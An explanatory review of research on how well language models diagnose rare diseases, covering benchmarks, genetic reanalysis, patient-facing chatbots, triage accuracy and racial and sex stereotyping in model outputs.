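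Some problems will remain as models improve. Journals will continue to publish unusual cases, and choosing the best single diagnosis will still differ from estimating a probability. However capable a model is, it can't tell from one patient's symptoms how common a disease is among the clinic's other patients. The prompt has to include that information, or the model has to look it up.

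## How well do language models find rare diseases?

Researchers usually test language models on cases in which doctors have already confirmed a rare disease. They remove the diagnosis, give the model the rest of the case and ask it for a ranked list of possible diseases. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the right disease comes first, and top-10 accuracy is the share in which it appears in the first ten.

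In an early test, *RareBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave 11 models the symptoms from 2,185 cases of 421 rare diseases, collected from public databases and a Beijing hospital. GPT-4 did best. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) used 5,213 published cases of genetic disease to compare seven language models with Exomiser, a specialist tool that matches a patient's features to known diseases. Software turned each case into a prompt listing the patient's age, sex and findings, with an average of 16 findings per case.

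Two later tests used hospital notes. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 145 American patients. Yang and colleagues trained their own model, RareSeek-R1, on about 149,000 rare-disease texts, including nearly 49,000 patient records, and tested it on notes from other hospitals.

| Test | What the system received | System | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
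| RareBench, 2,185 cases | Symptoms | GPT-4 | 32.3% |
| Reese and colleagues, 5,213 cases | Symptoms, age and sex | o1-preview (OpenAI, 2024) | 23.6% |
| | Symptoms | Exomiser | 35.5% |
| Eiz AlDin and colleagues, 145 patients | About 128 findings per patient, taken from notes | Llama 3.3 70B | 19.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, 283 patients | Full notes | GPT-5 | 57.8% |
| | Full notes | RareSeek-R1 | 71.9% |

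The results in the table can't be used to rank the systems, because the patients, the information and the marking rules all differed. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the newest general-purpose model in the table. Another approach is to use agentic systems, in which a language model plans several steps and uses other tools. Yang and colleagues say that one of these, DeepRare, brings modest gains but still depends on software to extract the patient's symptoms correctly.

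### Symptom lists and hospital notes

A model's accuracy on the same patients can vary widely with how much of their notes it is given. When Yang and colleagues gave RareSeek-R1 the full notes of 4,306 patients, it ranked the right disease first in 68.4% of cases. When they gave it only the symptom terms that software had extracted from those notes, its accuracy fell to 19.2%. Exomiser, which needs such terms, ranked the right disease first in 5.7% of cases.

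Exomiser did much better on the cases in Reese's test because people had carefully prepared those symptom lists, whereas automatic extraction produces many irrelevant terms. Yang and colleagues removed every term that didn't match the official profile of the patient's disease. Among patients with more than four matching terms, Exomiser's top-5 accuracy rose from 13% to 43%. This filtering requires knowing the diagnosis, so clinicians couldn't use it to make one.

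On 75 cases from the Beijing hospital, GPT-4 put the right disease first 39 times when given a list of the patient's features and 34 times when given the text of the record. Chen and colleagues think the list helped by leaving out irrelevant details, though a difference of five cases could be due to chance.

Notes contain useful evidence that a symptom list omits, such as scans, family history and responses to treatment. But they can also reveal what the doctors already suspected. Yang and colleagues give the example of sildenafil, a drug whose use points to pulmonary arterial hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). A doctor who prescribes it for that purpose has already thought of the disease.

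RareSeek-R1 also named the right disease in 47.5% of cases from the chief complaint alone, a short statement of why the patient came. A complaint such as weakness or fever fits hundreds of conditions, so the model may have had other clues. Some complaints may have mentioned an earlier finding. The model's training records also came from the same hospitals as these cases, so it may have learned which rare diseases they treat most often. Its good results at other hospitals make this second explanation less likely, but notes from those hospitals could also mention earlier findings. Accuracy on full notes therefore shows what a model can do once an investigation is well advanced, and it may be much lower at a first visit.

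For MIMIC-RD, software searched the notes of 1,000 hospital patients for names of rare diseases, and medical students checked that the patients had them. The models received a long list of each patient's findings, without the surrounding text. The rare disease did not have to be the reason for the hospital stay, so if someone with a long-standing rare disease came in with pneumonia, many of the findings would concern the pneumonia. Eiz AlDin and colleagues found that the models did better when more of the findings matched the disease's usual profile.

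Language models have scored higher on cases written to resemble a textbook. Reese and colleagues cite a study of 63 such cases, each with two to five characteristic features, in which models included the right disease in their top ten 81% to 89% of the time. In Reese and colleagues' own test, the best language model did so 36.8% of the time.

### What counts as a right answer

One system can appear better than another on top-1 accuracy but not on top-10 accuracy. On 1,197 public cases from RareBench, RareSeek-R1 put the right disease first in 39.2% of cases and Exomiser in 23.2%, but they included it in their top ten about equally often (57.7% and 57.5%). RareSeek-R1 would therefore be more helpful to a doctor who read only the first suggestion, but the two would be about equally helpful to one prepared to check all ten.

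Measured accuracy also depends on the marking rules. Exomiser's top-1 accuracy was 35.5% in Reese's test but 27.0% when Yang and colleagues ran it on what appears to be the same set of 5,213 cases. Reese and colleagues accepted the name of a closely related group of diseases, such as Bardet-Biedl syndrome for any of its genetic forms. Yang's main score required an exact match, which probably explains much of the gap. Human markers can also disagree. In an earlier study of 80 difficult cases, two markers agreed on only 66% of the scores.

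Some of Reese's team belong to the consortium that developed Exomiser, so they had an interest in its success. But Yang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival model, also found that Exomiser beat theirs on these cases when both had only symptoms (27.0% against 21.0%). Their model did better than Exomiser only when it could look up links between genes, symptoms and diseases in a database, which raised its score to 41.4%.

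Language models may also have been trained on RareBench's public cases and Reese's cases, which would inflate their scores. But o1-preview got most of Reese's cases wrong, so memorization can't have helped it much once software had reduced each case to a list. Exomiser may have benefited from the publications that described these cases, because its disease profiles come partly from published reports.

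*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduced this risk by using 158 unpublished records from a Chinese hospital. The best model, again o1-preview, included the right disease in its top ten for 70.3% of patients. This score isn't comparable with Reese's because the records covered only nine blood diseases, but it shows that a model can do well on cases it is unlikely to have seen. All seven models had trouble with four of the diseases, including AL amyloidosis, in which abnormal proteins build up in the organs. Those four had fewer publications than most of the others, and the patients' records contained fewer telling keywords. Acquired haemophilia also had few publications, but the models diagnosed it easily, so a lack of publications may matter less when the record contains clear signs of the disease.

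### Adding genetic data

Most known rare diseases have a genetic cause, and a patient's DNA can distinguish between diseases that look alike. Yang and colleagues tested RareSeek-R1 on 147 patients who had both hospital notes and a shortlist of suspicious DNA variants. Its top-1 accuracy was 31.2% with notes alone, 47.7% with variants alone and 57.5% with both. Accuracy with both rose to 77.0% when the model could also search the database.

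Exomiser also improves with genetic data. Reese and colleagues report that, with such data, it put the right gene first for 82.6% of 4,877 patients in a British genome project. All of those patients had a confirmed genetic diagnosis, though, so the data contained the right gene. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) states that, in practice, roughly half of people with rare diseases remain undiagnosed after extensive testing and specialist review.

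### Reopening 376 unsolved cases

In a June 2026 study in *NEJM AI*, researchers from OpenAI, Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital gave 376 unsolved cases to o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI model that can search the scientific literature. For each patient, the model received a coded list of symptoms and a filtered table of genetic variants, usually with data from both parents. It proposed genetic causes and set out the evidence for each. At least two team members reviewed every candidate, and a certified laboratory had to confirm a finding before it counted as a diagnosis.

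The work led to 18 diagnoses, or 4.8% of the cases. Other doctors had already made seven of these diagnoses, which were missing from the records the team reviewed, so 11 were new (2.9% of the cases). The success rate varied widely by type of patient, with 10 diagnoses among 100 children with neurodevelopmental conditions and only 2 among 200 children who had died suddenly.

The researchers did not measure the work that false positives caused, so no count of the wrong candidates is available. Alan Beggs, one of the study's authors, said in OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026) that the model usually names between two and half a dozen possible variants per case, and that perhaps none is right. If that held for all 376 cases, the experts considered roughly 750 to 2,250 candidates, or 40 to 125 for each diagnosis, and rejected nearly all of them.

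Beggs said that an analyst still faces several thousand variants per patient after filtering out the common ones. His colleague Catherine Brownstein described spending several hours on one variant before realising that it couldn't be the cause. A shortlist of six is a great improvement on thousands, but reviewing one for each of hundreds of patients could still take a long time.

Older methods also find diagnoses in unsolved cases. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* describes an automated database search, without a language model, of 4,411 undiagnosed patients. The search returned an average of 1.45 variants per patient and led to diagnoses for 120 people (2.7%), or about one for every 53 variants. In *Systematic analysis of inheritance pattern determination in genes*, re-examining 553 unsolved cases produced 33 diagnoses (about 6%).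 Earlier studies had reported gains of 5% to 12%.

The 4.8% yield from Boston is therefore ordinary, although experts had already reviewed many of the cases several times, which makes further diagnoses harder to find. The study is good evidence that a language model can produce useful leads, but it can't show that the model found more than another method would have, because it had no comparison group in which experts re-examined similar cases without the model.

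The workflow looked far more accurate when the team tested it on cases with a known answer. In both of two runs, it found the right gene and variant for 48 of 51 patients with various rare conditions, and the right diagnosis for 45 of 57 patients with neuromuscular disease. The team used these tests to refine its prompts, which may have raised the scores. Solved cases are also easier, since someone has already solved them. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) blurred this distinction by reporting that the researchers ran 18 patients' data through the model, as if the model had solved every case.

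### One common disease and one rare one

These scores don't show whether the models were worse at diagnosing rare diseases than common ones. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) tested four models on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 cases of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. The models made a first diagnosis from the patient's history and a final one after receiving examination and test results.

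| Model | COPD: first | COPD: final | Polychondritis: first | Polychondritis: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 93% | 32% | 71% |
| Doubao 1.5 | 82% | 89% | 36% | 79% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 89% | 93% | 11% | 25% |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 89% | 82% | 7% | 29% |

When the history fits both a common and a rare condition, the common one is usually the better guess, so a low score for identifying the rare disease at first diagnosis isn't necessarily a fault. The final diagnosis is a fairer test because by then the models had the evidence that should outweigh the low base rate. DeepSeek and Doubao used that evidence well, but Kimi and Leftdoctor still missed about three-quarters of the cases.

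Wang and colleagues sorted the 61 mistakes behind the 55 wrong final diagnoses in polychondritis cases. In 9 of them, a model noticed signs of the rare disease but still preferred a common one. Models ignored negative findings more often, in 21 mistakes. This can also keep a model too close to the base rates, because a negative test for a common disease makes rarer explanations more likely. In another 14 mistakes, the model overlooked a distinctive feature.

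The study included only one rare disease and one common one, so it can't separate the effect of rarity from other differences between them. Polychondritis might be harder to recognise even if it were common, because it can affect several organs, whereas COPD mainly affects the lungs. The researchers also ran each case only once per model.

### How a model's list changes a doctor's diagnosis

Most of these systems would advise a doctor, so their value depends partly on how the doctor uses their suggestions. Yu and colleagues asked 28 doctors to diagnose five cases of rare blood disease each. The doctors gave one answer on their own, another after seeing o1's ten suggested diagnoses, and a third after reading its reasoning.

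The list significantly improved the answers of recently trained doctors and of specialists in other fields. Blood specialists, who started from a higher level, did not improve significantly. The reasoning added no significant further benefit, so most of the help came from the disease names. This is consistent with the view that many errors come from missing knowledge, since a doctor who has the right name can often recognise that it fits.

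When the list left out the right disease, the doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse. The odds of an answer not improving were about 46 times as high as when the list included the disease, though this estimate is very imprecise (range 6 to almost 5,900). Yu and colleagues conclude that wrong output often misleads doctors. Their figure is weak evidence for that, because it combines answers that got worse with answers that did not change, and a doctor who was wrong both before and after seeing the list was not misled by it. The doctors rated the wrong lists as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so their ratings don't show that they could have spotted the error in time.

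*How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas which suggests that doctors keep trusting an AI's judgement even when new clinical information shows it is wrong.

Yang and colleagues also found that RareSeek-R1's analysis helped doctors. Nine doctors diagnosed 110 patients with rare diseases, then diagnosed them again two weeks later with the model's analysis. Top-1 accuracy rose from 37.6% to 54.5% among junior doctors and from 57.6% to 67.0% among senior ones. No comparison group diagnosed the cases twice without the model, so some of the gain may have come from the second attempt.

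### Patients who do not have a rare disease

Almost all of the patients in these tests had a rare disease or, in Boston, a strong reason to suspect one. A model could assume this without lowering its score. Some prompts encouraged the assumption. Eiz AlDin and colleagues asked for the ten most likely rare diseases, and Chen and colleagues told the models that they were rare disease specialists. As with the symptom checker audits, a system would get the same score on these tests even if it also suggested a rare disease to most people with an ordinary headache.

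One part of RareBench mixed 60 patients who had rare diseases with 467 who had common diseases that cause similar symptoms, and the models chose from a list of 77 diseases. GPT-4 ranked the correct disease first in 46.1% of cases. That score combines both groups, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-4 suggested a rare disease for a patient with a common one.

A Canadian children's hospital screens ordinary patients for rare diseases. Instead of using a language model, its program, ThinkRare, applies expert-written criteria to the records of several hundred thousand children and flags a few for specialist assessment. Spichak reports 21 new diagnoses and a "70% success rate so far". If this means that 70% of the flagged children who completed testing had a rare disease, there were about nine false alarms. The success rate does not measure how many children with rare diseases the program failed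 to flag.

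## What happens when patients describe their own symptoms to a chatbot?

Someone who opens a chatbot usually types a sentence or two about what feels wrong. The chatbot has to find out the rest, whereas a hospital record already contains what doctors learned by asking, examining and testing.

That first message may fit hundreds of conditions. With so little evidence, a sensible list of possible causes will mostly follow the base rates, and the fate of an unlikely disease depends on the next question. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who tell a chatbot about a bad headache have a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. The pain peaks within a minute in 90% of people with a bleed and 5% of the others, while 60% of both groups find bright light unpleasant. (All these figures are invented.)

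| What the chatbot learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Bad headache only | | 0.1% |
| The pain peaked within a minute | 18 | 1.8% |
| The pain built up slowly | 0.11 | 0.01% |
| Bright light is unpleasant | 1 | 0.1% |

If catching a bleed does 100 times as much good as an unnecessary trip to hospital does harm, the action threshold for sending someone to hospital is about a 1% chance of a bleed. The question about onset can therefore settle what the chatbot should advise. A doctor might well ask the question about light for other reasons, but the answer can't settle whether to send the person to hospital.

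Patients often don't know which facts matter, so they leave some out. If the patient never mentions how the headache began, the probability of a bleed should stay close to 0.1%. A model that treated silence as "no" would lower it tenfold and might dismiss the bleed without asking about the headache's onset.

### Asking for the wrong facts

Current models are poor at choosing what to ask. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the opening facts of 181 cases and let it request more, one at a time. After three requests, its diagnosis was right in 33.1% of cases. A lack of medical knowledge can't explain its failures, because it could diagnose these cases from the complete record.

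The model then saw each complete case, without the diagnosis, and picked out the most useful facts. Given only the top three, it was right in 73.5% of cases. The gap narrowed with more requests but did not close. After twelve, the model was right in 52.5% of cases with the facts it had asked for and 77.3% with the facts it had picked from the complete case.

A quarter of the model's requests asked for a fact it already had, and another 16% matched nothing in the record, so three requests produced about two new facts on average. But when Ling cut the hindsight selection to the same number of facts, it still led to the right diagnosis in 63.0% of cases, so most of the gap came from which facts the model obtained rather than how many. In 65% of cases, the model made six requests without uncovering the fact it later ranked as most useful. Giving the model a menu of possible requests didn't help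 either.

Judging questions in hindsight is unfairly strict, because a good question can have an uninformative answer. Asking how a headache began is sensible even if the answer is that it built up slowly, but someone who already knew the answer would pick a more telling fact. Without hindsight, even a perfect questioner would probably score below 73.5% after three questions. A fairer comparison would be with a program that always asked the question it expected to narrow the list most, though repeating questions is a fault by any standard.

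### Stopping too soon

A model also has to determine when it has enough evidence to make a diagnosis. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) divided 1,050 published cases into about 26 observations each and revealed them one by one. After each observation, a model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. Three other models had marked the earliest point at which the evidence left only one of the ten, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

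The researchers tested nine models, seven of them also in "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. Here are four of the seven:

| Model | Answered too early | Too early, thinking | Accuracy | Accuracy, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% | 100% | 55% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37% | 94% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25% | 97% | 71% | 29% |

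Thinking made the models answer much sooner, and most became much less accurate. They usually had the knowledge they needed. In cases where a model had answered too early, Feng and colleagues made it wait until the marked point, and accuracy rose by 30 to 48 percentage points.

Stopping early is especially risky for someone with a rare disease, because it takes more evidence to outweigh a low base rate. A disease with a prior of 1 in 100 needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 100 to reach even odds, while one with a prior of 1 in 10,000 needs about 10,000. A model that stops after three facts will rarely have enough evidence to diagnose the second disease.

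The outcome also changed in 29% to 53% of cases when the researchers rearranged the observations that came before the marked point. Under Bayes' rule, the same facts lead to the same probability in any order. The models' probabilities at the marked point barely differed between orders, so the outcomes changed mainly because of when the models answered. Patients mention symptoms in whatever order they think of them, so two people with the same illness could get different diagnoses.

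The test's standard for "enough evidence" is stricter than medicine requires. A chatbot should send someone with a suspected bleed to hospital even if the probability of a bleed is only 2%, long before it has ruled out every alternative. It can therefore be right to give urgent advice when it is still too early to commit to a diagnosis. The cases also came from medical journals, which favour unusual diseases, so a hasty guess at a common illness would be wrong more often in this test than in a clinic.

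### Letting the model lead the interview

Most chatbots let the user decide what to talk about. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot does better when it runs the interview. The researchers recruited 13,917 people through the Fitbit app and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of an experimental Google chatbot.

Of the five versions, the first simply responded to whatever the user wrote about health. The second asked a fixed set of questions that medical students learn, such as when the problem began and what makes it worse. The third used the same set but could skip irrelevant questions. The last two made up their own questions. One updated its list of possible diagnoses after every reply, and the other gave a list only at the end.

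The researchers checked the lists using 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and a panel of doctors reviewed 517 of these cases in detail. Top-5 accuracy was 77.5% for the two versions with standard questions and 72.1% for the two that made up their own, a difference that could be due to chance. All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the user-led one, by about 28% on average.

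The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those doctors wrote after reading the same conversations. But the doctors could not ask their own questions or examine anyone, so the result does not show that the chatbot would diagnose more accurately than a doctor in a consultation.

Top-5 accuracy on everyday illness is a poor measure of how well a chatbot diagnoses rare diseases. If 5 of the 517 people had a rare disease and the chatbot missed all of them, its score would fall by only about one percentage point. Few such people could have been in the sample anyway, unless they already knew their diagnosis. The researchers asked for diagnoses at the start and again after two weeks, but half of the rare disease patients surveyed by Faye and colleagues had waited about nine months or longer for one.

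Like the scores in the symptom checker audits, this measure doesn't count false alarms. More than 90% of participants reported no diagnosis. Many of them may have had something that cleared up by itself, and they are the people for whom a rare disease on the list would most likely be a false alarm. Breda and colleagues found that people who reported a diagnosis were similar to the rest in age, sex and type of illness. But for those who reported none, the type of illness presumably came from the chatbot's list, so we can't tell from the comparison how often that list was wrong.

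### What gets lost between the model and the user

A correct list only helps if the user draws the right conclusion from it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios and asked them to imagine facing the problem at home. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or their own knowledge.

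The researchers counted how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage:

| Stage | Share with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the full scenario by itself | 95% |
| The model talks to a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| The participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

Roughly a quarter of the correct answers were lost because users didn't give the model all the necessary information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opening messages left out necessary information, and the user supplied more of it later in only 7 of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could say.

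The second loss was larger. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants then listed 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. A longer list with more rare diseases would have contained the right answer more often, but these users would have had even more trouble finding it.

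Compared with chatbot users, people in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and were also more likely to name a dangerous one. All the groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

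These participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache knows things about it that no written scenario includes, and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. Breda's results suggest that a model-led interview can recover much of the information lost at the first stage. They don't address the second stage, because they cover only what was on the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it.

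### Too cautious and not cautious enough

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. That month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues asked it how urgently the patients in 60 vignettes needed care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). The vignettes came from 30 scenarios, each written once with symptoms alone and once with test results or examination findings added. The researchers ran each vignette in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and remarks from friends or family, and collected 960 answers.

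Half of the vignettes had a single correct answer:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies and over-triaged 65% of the cases that people could have monitored at home. There are several ways a system can be too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others.

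The researchers suspect a tendency to choose the middle of the scale. A model that leans towards "see a doctor" when unsure will overrate the urgency of the mildest cases and underrate that of the most serious ones. The scale also contributes, because any mistake about the mildest cases has to be over-triage and any mistake about emergencies has to be under-triage.

Each step on the scale also has its own action threshold. A visit to the doctor is a small burden, so a model may recommend one even when serious disease is very unlikely, yet have too high a threshold for recommending a hospital. Making such a model more cautious overall would catch more emergencies but send even more people with sore throats to the doctor.

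The two errors also had different causes. Over-triage came largely from missing information. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of the mildest cases without test results, compared with 34% with them. For a sore throat, a negative strep test eliminated the error. The extra findings did not improve triage of emergencies. In an asthma case, the model identified raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

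The 52% figure comes from only two scenarios. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it under-triaged none. Across all six emergencies, the rate is 17%. The test is good evidence that the system could miss an emergency that was still developing, but it doesn't establish what share of all emergencies the system would miss.

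The format may also have affected the results. The prompt made the model choose one of four letters, so it could not give the conditional advice chatbots often give, such as to go to hospital if an inhaler doesn't help within an hour. It also could not ask questions to learn more. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation but argue that real users would fare worse, because they leave out symptoms and misapply advice. Bean's results support that concern, though a chatbot that asked good questions might make up for some of the missing information. The test used one prompt template over three days, and the service ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini.

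Newer models have done better in other tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases and over-triaged 5.3%, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% and over-triaged 7.3%. For high-risk cases, under-triage ranged from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22% for Grok. Neither model was ChatGPT Health, and the cases were different, so these figures don't show how much that product has improved.

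Six models averaged 89% in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*. They recognised most emergencies but often confused problems that needed a clinic visit with problems that people could watch at home. Half of the vignettes were emergencies, whereas ordinary users mostly have milder complaints, so that confusion would affect a larger share of the advice they receive.

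### Ninety-eight patients in Boston

Google's AMIE, a chatbot designed to interview patients, keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information, and bases its questions on both. Before giving its assessment, it asks further questions to tell the most likely diagnoses apart, then summarises the information it has gathered so that the patient can correct it.

The March preprint of *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 98 patients at a Boston primary care practice who talked to the conversational AI AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. Their doctors received the conversations before seeing them. Google's parent company paid for the study. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced its publication in that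 journal in October.

Three doctors reviewed each patient's records eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75%, and somewhere in its list of up to seven in 90%. In just over half of the cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so a correct answer often meant that AMIE agreed with the patient's doctor. Eight weeks is also too short to identify many rare diseases.

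Other doctors, who did not know which list was whose, rated AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors. AMIE's lists were usually longer, so the researchers cut both to the same length to hide who wrote them. This removed the bottom of AMIE's lists, where unlikely diseases would tend to be, so the ratings are little help in judging how often AMIE raised false alarms. The raters found the human doctors' plans for tests and treatment more practical and better value for money. Brodeur and colleagues think AMIE considered a wider range of diseases because it could not examine patients or read their records.

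AMIE's confidence rose as a conversation went on, whether or not it was getting closer to the right diagnosis. When its final list of diagnoses was right, AMIE had usually been more accurate from the first exchange and improved with further questions. More questions didn't help when the list was wrong. AMIE's confidence would therefore be a poor guide to when it should stop asking questions or hand over to a doctor.

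A doctor watched every conversation with AMIE live and could stop it if a patient seemed at risk of harm. No doctor had to, but with only 100 completed conversations, the true rate of such incidents could still be as high as 3%. Clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care, and the study left out pregnant patients and mental health complaints, so it could not test whether AMIE would recognise a real emergency.

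The supervising doctors stepped in to correct or add something in three cases, according to the preprint, or up to six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). In one, AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. In another, the supervisor asked more about the patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency, and in a third, the supervisor told the patient when to seek emergency care.

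## Why do irrelevant details lead a model to the wrong disease?

People who describe their symptoms also mention their jobs, holidays, relatives and pets. Only some of these details help identify the disease. A language model that gives weight to the irrelevant ones can suggest a rare disease for no good reason, or miss one in a patient who isn't typical of people who have it.

### Is the detail a real clue?

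A spurious association is a learned link between a detail and a disease when the detail doesn't change the disease's probability among the people the system serves. The detail's likelihood ratio in that population measures how much it changes the probability. If the ratio is close to 1, the system should ignore the detail.

People can catch psittacosis, a rare lung infection, from birds such as pet parrots. In an invented example, 1 in 1,000 pneumonia patients at a clinic has psittacosis, and 40% of patients with psittacosis keep a bird, compared with 2% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 20, so keeping a bird raises the probability of psittacosis from 0.1% to about 2%. That is enough to justify asking whether the bird has been ill, but psittacosis is still unlikely.

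| Detail | A clue | Not a clue |
|---|---|---|
| Recent travel | Fever after a trip to a country with malaria | The same fever, if it began before the trip |
| Ancestry | Anaemia in someone whose family comes from a region where sickle cell disease is common | A sore throat in the same person |
| Sex | Joint pain, because rheumatoid arthritis is more common in women | An infected cut |
| Occupation | Breathlessness in a shipyard worker who handled asbestos | Breathlessness in a shipyard accountant who never went near it |
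| Pet | Pneumonia in someone who keeps a parrot | Pneumonia in someone whose aunt abroad keeps one |

Even a detail that is linked to a disease can be too weak a clue to affect the diagnosis. In England, for example, moyamoya disease is much more common in Black people than in White people, but it is so rare in both groups that ancestry alone is no reason to suggest it.

The likelihood ratio also depends on the evidence the system already has. For example, ancestry often matters only because it makes a particular gene more likely, so it adds no information once a test has ruled out the gene.

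### Stereotyped patients

Models learn from text to associate some diseases with particular kinds of people. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to invent 1,000 patients for each of 18 diseases. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 966 of the patients were Black and 835 were women. Both groups have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but GPT-4 exaggerated the difference. Of the patients with rheumatoid arthritis whose sex it stated, 97% were women.

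This kind of exaggeration most harms people who don't fit the stereotype. Suppose women make up 75% of the people with a disease and half of the population. Being a man then has a likelihood ratio of 25/50, or 0.5. If a model assumes that 97% of patients are women, the ratio for a man falls to 3/50, or 0.06. The model then underestimates a man's odds of having the disease by a factor of about eight, while it overestimates a woman's odds by only about 30%.

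However, a model may write stereotyped patients without diagnosing by stereotype. When asked for one typical patient, it might choose a woman every time even if it had learned that a quarter of patients are men. Zack and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-4 on 19 teaching cases, changing only the patient's race or sex, which should not have affected the list of diagnoses. In seven cases, the change significantly affected how GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. In one of these, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 ranked glandular fever first for every White patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the rest, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first.

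To find the source of these links, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, counted how often terms for race appeared near the same 18 diseases in a large collection of web text, books and academic papers. Only about 8% of disease mentions had such a term nearby, and 46% of those terms referred to Black people, who make up 12% of the US population. That share is inflated because "black" is also a colour, and writers often mention race only when a patient is not White.

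Word counts explain only part of GPT-4's behaviour. For high blood pressure and sarcoidosis, it overrepresented Black patients much more than the text did. It also overrepresented Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, although the text underrepresented them. Hansen and colleagues suggest that models may learn strong links from a small amount of text, or form them indirectly, for example by linking race to poverty and poverty to illness.

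Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did no better when Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated Zack's experiment:

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median excess of Black patients, in percentage points | 15 | 44 | 31 |
| Diseases with a racial group's share off by more than 20 points | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
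| Diseases with the share of women off by more than 20 points | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group, without figures, and the model then chose a patient from that group. This may mistake the risk of disease within a group for the group's share of patients, much as doctors reversed a probability in the Harvard question. If Black Americans have three times the average risk of everyone else, they still make up only about 29% of patients, because they are a minority of the population. A model that always chose a patient from the highest-risk group would make that share 100%.

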